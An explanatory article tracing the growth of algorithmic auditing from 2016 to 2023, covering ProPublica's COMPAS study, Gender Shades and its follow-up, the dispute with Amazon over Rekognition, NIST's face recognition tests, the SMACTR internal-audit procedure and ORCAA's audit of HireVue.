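# How algorithmic auditing became a field, 2016–2023

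## What an algorithmic audit is, and the first auditors up to 2016

In an algorithmic audit, also called an AI audit, an auditor evaluates an automated system against stated criteria and reports the findings to the system's owner, the public or an authority such as a regulator or court. The system might score defendants, rank job applicants or recognise faces. The criteria might concern accuracy, bias, security or compliance with a law.

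Algorithmic auditing grew into a field in about seven years. In 2016 the American mathematician Cathy O'Neil opened an auditing company with no clients. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a scan of the field, lists 438 people at 189 organisations who carried out algorithmic audits or did closely related work. By then New York City had passed a law requiring audits of automated hiring tools, the first of its kind in the United States. It took effect in 2023.

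### Who audits, and what they can see

Auditors differ in their relationship to the organisation whose system they examine. In a first-party, or internal, audit, the organisation's own staff examine the system. In a second-party audit, the organisation hires a contractor to do so. A third-party auditor has no contract with the organisation and is typically a journalist, academic, campaigning group or regulator.

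| Kind of audit | What the auditor can see | Who pays | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party | Potentially everything, including code, training data and internal documents | The organisation, through salaries | Usually only the organisation |
| Second-party | Whatever the contract allows, sometimes including code | The organisation, through a fee | The organisation, which may control publication |
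| Third-party | Often only public data, or the system's inputs and outputs | The auditor's own employer or funder | Usually the public |

Auditors with more access tend to be less independent. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) points out that staff have privileged access to documents and data, but that doubts about their independence remain. Outsiders may have to work from whatever is public. Some audit an organisation without telling it, and so have minimal access, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Outsiders do publish, however, while companies seldom release their internal audits. *Who Audits the Auditors?* gives one exception from 2018, when news broke that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm because an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

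Not everyone in the field uses these labels the same way. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, note that some would call a consultant hired by a company a "third party". Their own examples of third-party audits include a human rights assessment that Facebook commissioned from a non-profit, which was a second-party audit if the contract is the test. The difference matters to readers of an audit because an auditor who depends on the company for payment has a reason to go easy on it.

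Most third-party audits are black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only a system's inputs and outputs. The auditor can get this access through an API, the interface that a customer's software uses to call a company's model. The auditor can then send the model a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled test cases, and compare its answers with the labels.

An average score on a benchmark can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a benchmark holds 900 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 100 of darker-skinned people, and a model gets 9 of the first group and 31 of the second wrong. Its overall error rate is 4%, but its subgroup error rates (the share of wrong answers within each group) are 1% for lighter-skinned people and 31% for darker-skinned people. Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of commercial face-analysis products, compared subgroup error rates in this way.

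### Roots in tests for housing and job discrimination

The algorithmic audit draws more on a field experiment that social scientists use to detect discrimination than on accountancy, as its name might suggest. Two applicants who match in every relevant respect but race or sex apply for the same flat or job. If the landlord or employer treats them differently, race or sex is the likely reason. Some researchers send trained testers in person. Others send fictitious résumés with names that signal race or sex. Résumés give researchers tighter control, because two human testers always differ in more than one way.

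Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace these experiments to civil rights activism. In the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups had few statutes to rely on, so they had to use persuasion and needed evidence of discrimination. Residents gathered some of this evidence through surveys they organised with training from researchers. In the 1970s, the federal housing department sponsored large in-person tests of how sellers and landlords treated Black homebuyers and tenants. Community groups still took part, and the results influenced federal policy.

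The partnership then weakened because it took time and money, universities did little to reward it, and social scientists came to expect more statistical rigour from one another. Researchers moved towards correspondence studies, which a small team can run on a large scale. In a well-known example, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each, and their fictitious Black applicants received far fewer callbacks than the white ones.

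Vecchione and colleagues accept that such control makes it easier to say what caused a difference in treatment, but they object that mailed résumés leave no role for local testers and yield no first-hand accounts of unfair treatment. Many researchers also send the matched applications to different employers, so they can measure discrimination across a market but cannot identify which employers discriminate. Algorithm auditors usually examine one identifiable system and can name the company responsible. They could therefore do what the early activists did, but only if they work with the people the system affects.

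Researchers were testing software for discrimination before the practice had a settled name. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney reported that searches for Black-sounding names were 25% more likely than searches for white-sounding ones to bring up Google ads hinting at an arrest record. Penn HCI's lecture slides, *AI Auditing*, place this result near the start of AI auditing. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed adapting the audit study to online platforms. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) credits Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues with first formally proposing the term.

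Sandvig and colleagues compared five designs:

- In a code audit, the researcher reads the algorithm itself. There was a precedent, since US regulators had made airline reservation systems disclose how they ranked flights after American Airlines favoured its own. The authors doubted that reading code would reveal much, because a complex algorithm's behaviour depends on the data it receives.
- In a noninvasive user audit, real users report what a platform showed them. Memory is unreliable, and with no controlled comparison it is hard to establish cause.
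- In a scraping audit, a program sends a platform repeated queries and records the replies.
- In a sock puppet audit, programs pose as users who differ in a chosen trait. This is the closest relative of the résumé study.
- In a crowdsourced audit, paid or volunteer human testers take the place of the programs.

Scraping and sock puppets carried a legal risk in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, and a website's operator can largely define what counts as unauthorised. A lawyer had advised one of the four authors that scraping was almost certainly illegal. The four preferred the crowdsourced design largely because a person using a website by hand is unlikely to break the Act. They also expected companies to resist, because an algorithm audit would single out one firm, whereas a housing study had estimated discrimination among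 landlords in general.

### ProPublica's study of COMPAS

The best-known audit of the period, the American investigative newsroom ProPublica's May 2016 examination of COMPAS, used none of the five designs. COMPAS is software that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, and its maker, Northpointe, kept the formula secret. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of everyone rated in 2013 and 2014, 18,610 people, from the Broward County sheriff. They kept the 11,757 people whose scores dated from before trial and matched them to public criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

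The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some other minor violations. They treated any score of 5 or more as "higher risk". They could then compare the rating with the outcome for 7,214 people.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: share of those who did not reoffend whom COMPAS rated higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
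| False negative rate: share of those who reoffended whom COMPAS rated low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Predictive value: share of those rated higher risk who reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that the software was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe pointed to the last row, arguing that the test was racially neutral because a higher-risk score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups.

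Both sides had their arithmetic right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Groups A and B have 100 defendants each, of whom 50 reoffend in group A and 20 in group B. In each group, the score flags 60% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffend, and the score flags them | 30 | 12 |
| Do not reoffend, but the score flags them | 20 | 8 |
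| Predictive value | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| False positive rate | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

In both groups, 60% of the people flagged reoffend, yet a person in group A who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. Suppose the maker cuts the false positives in group A from 20 to 5, to bring the false positive rate down to group B's 10%, and still catches the same 30 reoffenders. Then 30 of the 35 people flagged in group A reoffend, or 86%, against 60% in group B, so a flag is now a stronger sign of reoffending in group A.

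Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, PPV is the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR, unless the score never flags anyone wrongly. In the Broward data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. That December, ProPublica reported in *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* that four groups of scholars working separately had reached the same conclusion.

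An auditor therefore has to choose a measure and defend the choice on more than statistical grounds. Chouldechova treats fairness as a social and ethical concept, and her analysis depends on what a high score does to a person. Where a high score brings a harsher penalty, a higher false positive rate means more punishment for people who would not have reoffended. That is a good reason to prefer ProPublica's measure when a court is deciding whom to detain, but a weaker one when a high score brings help, such as a place on a support programme.

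None of these measures solves the problem that an arrest is an imperfect sign of a crime. In *recidivism risk algorithms are inherently discriminatory* (2017), a post on her blog mathbabe, O'Neil argued that police had watched Black neighbourhoods more closely, which made Black people more likely to be arrested, so the arrests used to check the scores were themselves biased.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in the study. The reporters had kept 998 reoffenders whose scores were less than two years old but dropped everyone else with scores that recent, which raised the apparent reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error lowers the predictive value to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants. The false positive rates do not change, because they count only people who did not reoffend, so ProPublica's main finding stands.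 Barenstein could check the study because ProPublica had put its data online, and Northpointe had missed the error when it used the same data in its rebuttal.

The audit had little effect in Broward County, where its data came from. At the end of 2016, county officials told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used the scores.

### O'Neil's company without clients

O'Neil welcomed the study the day after it appeared. In *ProPublica report* (2016), on her blog mathbabe, she wrote that the study's open data and methods set the standard for such work, and she hoped that corrections departments would now run the same checks themselves. The argument over measures began under her post within hours. A reader objected that if Italians eat pasta more often than Germans, a forecast can't be faulted for predicting that an Italian will eat it, even if that particular Italian doesn't. O'Neil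 answered that the real question was "whether we are all equal in front of the law".

Cathy O'Neil left a mathematics post at Barnard College for the hedge fund D.E. Shaw in 2007 and became a data scientist in advertising in 2011, according to *Cathy O'Neil* (2023), a profile in Amstat News. Her book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, published in autumn 2016, describes models that score people as teachers, borrowers or likely criminals. Scientific American's review of the book lists three traits that the harmful models share: opacity, scale and damage.

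On 22 July 2016 she announced O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, or ORCAA, on the same blog. She wrote in mathbabe's *Auditing Algorithms* (2016) that the company would begin as a consultancy and, if all went well, eventually become a more formal auditing firm with open methods and toolkits. At the time it had a web page and a legal filing but no clients.

She was still collecting techniques, and that day she had been reading about the Oaxaca decomposition, a method from economics that splits a gap between two groups' outcomes into two parts. One part comes from differences in the groups' attributes, such as income, and the other from differences in how much each attribute counts for each group. She noted that an auditor of a credit score would care about both the inputs and the weights. But the method didn't show how to fix a gap, and she saw the same limit in many of the tests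 she was studying: "we can detect problems but we don't learn how to address them."

By December she was more critical of ProPublica's work, telling the Los Angeles Times that it was "not a full-blown audit" because it had not gone far enough in understanding the different people with a stake in the scores. She wanted the police and civil rights activists to weigh the risk of freeing someone who would commit another crime against the risk of jailing someone who would not. In statistical terms, they would be deciding how many false negatives to accept in exchange for fewer false positives. ProPublica's tables could inform that decision but were not enough to settle it. She also wanted to know whether courts did better with risk scores than without them.

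She had promised open methods in July, but she said that if an organisation wanted its algorithm checked, she would sign a non-disclosure agreement and would not write up the results. ORCAA, which later audited the hiring company HireVue, still had no clients. She thought organisations preferred not to know whether their data was racist and had so far got away with it. In her view, they would start asking only if the law, a threat to their reputation or overwhelming public demand gave them a reason.

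## Gender Shades and the test of its effects, 2018–2020

Gender Shades, published in February 2018, threatened the reputations of three makers of face-analysis software at once. O'Neil thought companies needed this kind of pressure before they would want an audit. The paper's lead author then helped to retest the three companies' products, alongside products from two other companies, to find out what had changed.

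### A benchmark of parliamentarians

According to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* (2018), Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, came to the subject while working on an art installation that followed people's head movements. The commercial software behind it worked badly for darker-skinned users. She then submitted photographs of herself to several commercial programs. Some found no face in them, and when the programs did find one, they consistently got her gender wrong.

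For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) needed a benchmark with enough darker-skinned women. Such women made up only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark meant to be geographically diverse, while lighter-skinned men made up 59.4%. They therefore built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had a high share of women, and typical skin colours in the African and Nordic countries are near opposite ends of the human range. Timnit Gebru did the work as a student at Stanford, but by the time the paper appeared she had joined the research arm of Microsoft, one of the companies they audited.

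Gender Shades labelled faces by skin type instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries and people within one category can have very different skin. A dermatologist gave each face one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, so small labelling errors mattered less. For gender they used only "male" and "female", because the products returned no other labels, and they acknowledged that this left out transgender identities.

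In April and May 2017, Gender Shades tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++. A gender classifier labels a photographed face as male or female. The companies sold theirs through APIs, which gave the auditors direct access to the models with less legal risk than scraping a website.

| Error rate on the benchmark | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
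|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Microsoft's overall figure is an average of its four subgroup error rates, weighted by each group's share of the benchmark. In the same order as the table, the shares are 21.3%, 25.0%, 23.3% and 30.3%:

(0.213 × 20.8) + (0.250 × 6.0) + (0.233 × 1.7) + (0.303 × 0.0) = 4.4 + 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.0 = 6.3

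Darker women therefore account for 4.4 points of Microsoft's 6.3% overall error rate, or about 70% of its mistakes, although they are only about a fifth of the people. With IJB-A's mix of people and the same error rates for the four groups, Microsoft's overall error rate would be about 2.2%, making the problem even harder to see. MIT News reported that two of the products were wrong about 47% of the time for women with the darkest skin type, which is little better than chance.

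Poor photographs could have produced the same pattern. The European parliaments' pictures tended to be sharper than the African ones and to vary less in pose, so a classifier that was less accurate on poor pictures would also have seemed less accurate on dark skin. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South African members, whose photographs were high-resolution and the most consistent in pose and lighting. Of these members, 346 had darker skin and 91 had lighter skin. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker women and nobody else. Face++ misclassified 36.0% of the darker women and IBM 33.1%, while neither had an error rate above 6% for any other group.

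The lighter-skinned group is small, so its near-perfect scores are weak evidence on their own. The results for darker men are more informative. They sat for the same kind of official portraits as the darker women, and Microsoft's product classified all the men correctly, so neither the photography nor dark skin alone can explain the errors on darker women. *Gender Shades* suggested that the training data may have lacked certain facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that go along with darker skin.

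### Private warning, then publication

Buolamwini and Gebru warned the companies before they published. Their procedure resembled one from computer security, in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes even if the maker has done nothing. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, described the steps so that other auditors could follow them, under the name coordinated bias disclosure:

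1. The auditors documented the errors they had found in May 2017.
2. On 19 December 2017 they sent the paper to all three companies, with the companies' names left out.
3. The companies had just over seven weeks to respond before the findings became public.
4. On 9 February 2018 the New York Times reported the findings and linked to the full paper, which named the companies. Buolamwini presented it at an academic conference on 24 February.
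5. Alongside her own findings, Buolamwini presented the results that IBM had sent for its updated product.

Some earlier auditors had kept companies anonymous, so customers and reporters had nobody to question. Others had named a single company. Naming several rivals adds pressure because each knows the others have seen the same results. Once one fixes its product, the rest look worse and may lose customers until they fix theirs.

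### The re-test of August 2018

All three companies released new versions, IBM after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. On 21 August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji, of the University of Toronto, and Buolamwini tested the updated products on the benchmark. They added Amazon, which was promoting its face software, Rekognition, to police, and Kairos, a small face-recognition company whose head had responded publicly to Gender Shades.

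The error gap in the table is the difference in percentage points between a product's highest and lowest subgroup error rates.

| | Named in February 2018 | Error gap, May 2017 | Error gap, August 2018 | Overall error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | No test | 22.5 | 6.6% |
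| Amazon | No | No test | 31.4 | 8.7% |

At the named companies, the error rate for darker women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Even the smallest fall, IBM's, halved the rate, from 34.7% to 17.0%. Overall errors fell as well, so the companies improved results for darker women without losing general accuracy. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker women and Kairos's 22.5%, and neither made any mistakes on lighter men.

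All these rates exclude photographs in which a product found no face, so they don't count the failure that Buolamwini had encountered with her own pictures.

The contrast between named and unnamed companies suggests that naming a company leads it to improve, but does not prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so there was no way to tell how much they had improved over the same period without being named. Kairos was also an imperfect comparison because it had followed the audit closely.

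IBM's own account also weakens the causal claim. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of the company's Watson system, told MIT News in February 2018 that work on the new model had taken eight to nine months and that it "isn't specifically a response to her paper". If so, IBM had started about six months before the auditors wrote to it. But a company has an interest in saying it acted unprompted, and Puri added that IBM had checked the new model against her questions and benchmark.

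The products may also have improved more on this benchmark than on faces in general. The auditors had not given the photographs to any company, but the 2018 paper contained enough detail for others to rebuild the set, and IBM tested its own product on a replica. A company could have tuned its product to the kind of photographs in the benchmark, which were official portraits of politicians. A second benchmark of different people would have shown whether the gains carried over, but the re-test used only the original. Outsiders also could not inspect the new training data, and limits of this kind later drew researchers towards audits inside companies.

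Gender Shades probably had some effect. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their updates, and every company it named improved most on the group with the highest error rate in the audit. But the re-test can't separate the effect of publicity from that of work already under way.

### Amazon's objections

A day after the re-test was published in January 2019, Matt Wood, the general manager of artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, called it misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. His main objection was that the auditors had tested gender classification, a form of facial analysis, which describes a face. Police use facial recognition, which compares two images to judge whether they show the same person. Amazon used different technology and training data for each, so Wood argued that an error rate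 for one could not measure the accuracy of the other.

Buolamwini replied that any system that analyses faces needs checking for harmful bias, and that even an accurate one can be abused, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. Around 45 researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, then signed an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police, as Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* reported. O'Brien (2019), in *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI*, quotes their answer to Wood that bias in one system "is cause for concern in the other". That is a reasonable ground for testing facial recognition, but it does not show how often facial recognition makes errors.

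Wood also objected that the auditors had not stated a confidence threshold. Rekognition attaches a confidence score to each answer, and Amazon advised police to use only matches that scored at least 99%. A threshold can greatly change an audit's result, as IBM's figures show. On its replica of the benchmark, IBM counted only answers with a confidence above 99% and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker women. Raji and Buolamwini had accepted whichever label scored higher and measured 16.97%.

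In a hypothetical example, a product labels 100 darker-skinned women and gets 17 wrong. If 30 of the answers fall below the confidence threshold, including 15 of the wrong ones, the error rate among the rest is 2 in 70, or about 3%. But the product then has no usable answer for 30 of the women. A threshold may also exclude more answers for some groups than for others. In 2017, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged down to about 0.75 for darker-skinned women. A fair report would therefore give both the error rate above the threshold and the share of each group below it.

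A threshold also protects people only if customers use it. A sheriff's office in Oregon that used Rekognition said in a statement quoted by Biometric Update that it neither set nor used one. An analyst at the same office told O'Brien that the software's bias did not carry over into police action, because a human made the final decision. The American Civil Liberties Union had the same dispute with Amazon after directly testing the company's facial recognition, which falsely matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots. The test used the default threshold of 80%, and Amazon answered that police should use 99%.

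Wood also pointed out that the auditors had tested a version from before a major update in November 2018, which does limit what their figures show about the later product. He reported that Amazon had run the new version on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and had found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. But he gave no error rates for any group, and Amazon had sorted people by ethnicity, not skin type, so outsiders could not compare the result with the audit.

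### NIST tests face recognition itself

In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the direct test that the argument had lacked. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. They sided with Amazon on its main objection, noting that two studies widely cited as evidence about face recognition had tested gender classification instead.

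Their own results nevertheless justified the concern. They counted false positives, which wrongly match two people, and false negatives, which fail to match two pictures of one person. False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, whereas false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the problem depends on how developers build a system. Women had more false positives than men, but this difference was smaller than the difference by race.

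The size of the problem varied so much between algorithms that Grother and colleagues urged each owner to test its own. For some of the most accurate programs that search a whole database for a face, they could not detect any difference in false positives. They also noted that investigators often set no threshold and instead take a fixed number of the closest candidates from each search. Someone must then reject the wrong faces, so the outcome depends on that person's judgement as well as the software.

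The disparities have persisted despite large gains in accuracy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) reports that the error rate in one of NIST's standard tests fell by two-thirds between 2020 and 2025. Among the ten best algorithms as of March 2025, the false positive rate for West Africans was on average about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans, and the rate for women was 4.6 times the rate for men. Some developers have narrowed these differences in successive versions, while others have let them grow. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, also describes the leading algorithms as very accurate but generally uneven across groups.

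Such ratios can mislead. If one group's error rate falls from 2% to 1% and another's from 4% to 2%, the ratio stays at two even though both rates have halved. Estimates for narrow groups are also noisy, and mislabelled photographs can look like false matches. The chief scientist of a leading face-recognition company told the federation that in practice he saw differences of a factor of about 1.5 between racial groups.

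### Narrow fixes and the halt to police sales

A company can respond to a narrow audit by fixing only what the audit measured. Gender Shades covered one task, four groups and three companies, and a better score on it did not show whether the same companies' software recognised faces or estimated ages more fairly. A narrow audit concentrates pressure on a clear fault, but, as Raji and Buolamwini later accepted, it can also lead companies to fit their products to the groups and task in the audit.

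Collecting more images to make face datasets fairer can itself cause harm. In 2019 IBM released a collection of a million face images for studying diversity. Puri told O'Brien that the collection had benefited from IBM's contact with Buolamwini. IBM had taken the photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, where users had posted them under Creative Commons licences. Those licences allow others to reuse a picture, but the people pictured had never agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, from June 2019, Buolamwini warned a House committee that companies often respond to unbalanced data by collecting more, which raises problems of consent and privacy. *Saving Face*, a 2020 paper by Raji and others, also discussed the tension between making datasets fairer and protecting privacy.

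In *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* (2023), the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, announced that it would no longer supply the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark because European data protection law now covered many of the photographs. It planned to release the audited products' original outputs instead. Researchers could use those to check the 2018 study's calculations, but not to test a new product.

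More accurate software can also make surveillance more effective, so some campaigners wanted police to stop using face recognition altogether, and Gender Shades gave them evidence. Shareholders cited it when they asked Amazon to stop selling face recognition to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. The companies acted only in June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd. IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress passed a law. The companies had known about the errors for more than a year by then, so the protests appear to have been the immediate cause, though the audits supplied part of the argument.

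Some of the halts lasted better than others. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. The Algorithmic Justice League reported in 2023 that IBM no longer made face-recognition or face-analysis software and that Microsoft was retiring gender classification, but later that year IBM took a British government contract for a biometrics system that includes face matching. American police could still buy from other companies. In 2026 the Federation of American Scientists reported that 10% of US police departments used face recognition and listed Clearview among the most widely used suppliers.

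By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false face matches, mostly of Black people. Tests on clear portraits are a poor guide to how well software handles the images involved in such cases. In one case, police arrested Christopher Gatlin after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. He spent 17 months in jail for an assault he had not committed.

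## Audits inside companies and audits for paying clients, 2020–2021

Gender Shades and its re-test measured errors in finished products, but the auditors could not inspect the training data or keep a faulty product off the market. In January 2020, Raji and Gebru, who had each worked on one of those tests, joined seven other researchers in arguing that a company's own staff could do both. Eight of the nine worked at Google. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for such audits called SMACTR.

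According to the paper, outside auditors usually arrive after launch, when a system may already have harmed people. A company's own auditors can question the designers during development and recommend abandoning a product before anyone uses it.

Ordinary quality checks are not enough, because a system can work reliably and still do harm. Staff auditors therefore measure a product against the company's published AI principles, such as fairness and privacy. This lets the company choose the criteria for its own audit, and critics had already called such principles vague.

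### Methods from older industries

Raji and colleagues borrowed from three industries with long traditions of auditing. Financial firms give their internal auditors free access to people and records. US law requires medical device manufacturers to document each stage of a design, and they keep the evidence in a "design history file". Manufacturers must also state a device's intended use. This matters for software too, because the same algorithm carries very different risks when it is used to detect tumours rather than cats.

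SMACTR's checklists and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) came from aerospace. In an FMEA, engineers list the ways a design could fail, work out the effect of each failure and decide which ones to prevent first. In SMACTR, auditors rank each failure by combining its likelihood with its severity. For a camera triggered by smiles, one failure might be that the software doesn't recognise an autistic customer's smile, so the customer gets no picture. Tests would show how often this happens, and interviews would help the auditors judge how serious it is. As far as the authors knew, nobody had previously applied FMEA to the ethical risks of a large-scale AI product.

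### The smile-triggered photo booth

SMACTR stands for scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The paper illustrates it with an invented consultancy, Company X, whose client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles.

1. **Scoping:** What is the product for, and whom could it harm? The product team supplies a description of its requirements and confirms the principles it is meant to follow. The auditors write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. For the booth, they expect little worse than inconvenience or excluded customers.
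2. **Mapping:** Who builds the system, and how might it fail? The auditors interview staff, write up what they learn, record who is responsible for what and begin the FMEA. They notice that the booth may fail people with autism, or people whose culture has different norms about smiling.
3. **Artifact collection:** Do the documents needed for the audit exist? The auditors fill in a checklist. Product staff should supply a model card, which describes a model's intended uses and performance, and a datasheet, which describes a dataset's origin and contents. If either is missing, the auditors can demand it or write it themselves. The booth's model card warns that a smile may not mean happiness, and the datasheet shows that 78% of the people in the training photographs are 45 or younger.
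4. **Testing:** Does the system meet the principles? The auditors try inputs chosen to make it fail, then write up the results and a chart of the risks. The booth works less well for some under-represented groups, which conflicts with the fairness principle, and its use of face data puts privacy at risk.
5. **Reflection:** Should the product go ahead, and what has to change first? The auditors and engineers write a plan for reducing the risks together. The auditors then write the final report from a history file that holds all the documents. Company X could approve the booth after retraining the model on more varied faces, adding a privacy notice and leaving the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on.

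A second invented client wants software to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. The auditors would also test whether the model had learned to associate abuse with race or poverty. Company X might delay or cancel this project, because better training data would not settle whether anyone should build the tool or whether the team could make it safe enough. Since both clients are invented, the examples illustrate the procedure but don't test whether it catches faults that companies would otherwise miss.

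"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" acknowledges that internal auditors share their employer's interests and warns that an audit can turn into reputation management. It notes that in other industries, internal audits are only one part of a wider system of checks. SMACTR does not set a threshold for acceptable disparity, such as how close error rates must be between groups. The paper says only that the field could develop such standards. It also leaves companies to decide which systems to audit.

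### Two departures from Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper and together led Google's ethical AI team, had both left the company by the end of February 2021. Gebru's departure in December 2020 followed a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for staying and said she would agree on a leaving date if Google did not meet them. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her. Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said the paper had ignored relevant research and fell short of the company's standard for publication. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) describes the episode as an attempt to censor research critical of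 Google's business.

Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell, who had publicly criticised the treatment of Gebru, said she had tried to raise concerns about racial and gender inequity.

Google's dispute with Gebru was about a research paper, so it is not evidence that the company suppressed an internal audit. But even by Google's account, managers decided whether staff could publish under the company's name. Internal auditors are subject to the same control, and nothing in SMACTR protects them from losing their jobs if they report unwelcome findings.

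### O'Neil's clients

An outside auditing firm depends on its client for a fee instead of a salary. O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, had no clients in 2016 but later found some, including Rentlogic, which grades apartment buildings in New York. In the AlgorithmWatch interview *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions*, O'Neil said that only her audit of Rentlogic had produced a public document. The contract had not required Rentlogic to release it.

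She said in the same interview that her clients tended to have thoughtful algorithms, whereas the makers of the most destructive ones "would never hire me to audit them". If she is right, voluntary audits will make the industry look better than it is. She said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* that one reason companies avoided audits was that their lawyers feared finding a problem the company couldn't fix and could no longer plausibly deny knowing about.

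### The HireVue audit

HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, did hire her. The company needed to repair its reputation after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019 about HireVue's use of AI to score video interviews, including candidates' facial movements.

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of HireVue's software, a ready-made assessment for recent graduates and others early in their careers. Candidates answered questions on camera and played psychological games, and algorithms scored them in eight areas, such as adaptability. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest. The audit did not cover the custom assessments that HireVue built to predict outcomes such as an employee's sales.

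The auditors worked mainly through interviews in April and May 2020. They asked HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the algorithm could fail and what that would mean for them. They then placed people and concerns on a grid they call an ethical matrix to identify the most serious problems. HireVue drew up a list of tasks for each problem.

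HireVue set aside about 5% of videos for a person to assess because they contained too little speech to score. One finding was that this rate differed between ethnic groups. HireVue traced much of the difference to very short answers such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. After checking that the training data contained enough of these answers, it let the algorithm score them, which closed the gap in how often candidates went to human review. But HireVue had introduced the review because it feared that scoring such answers automatically could disadvantage some groups, and the report doesn't give the scores that these candidates received after the change.

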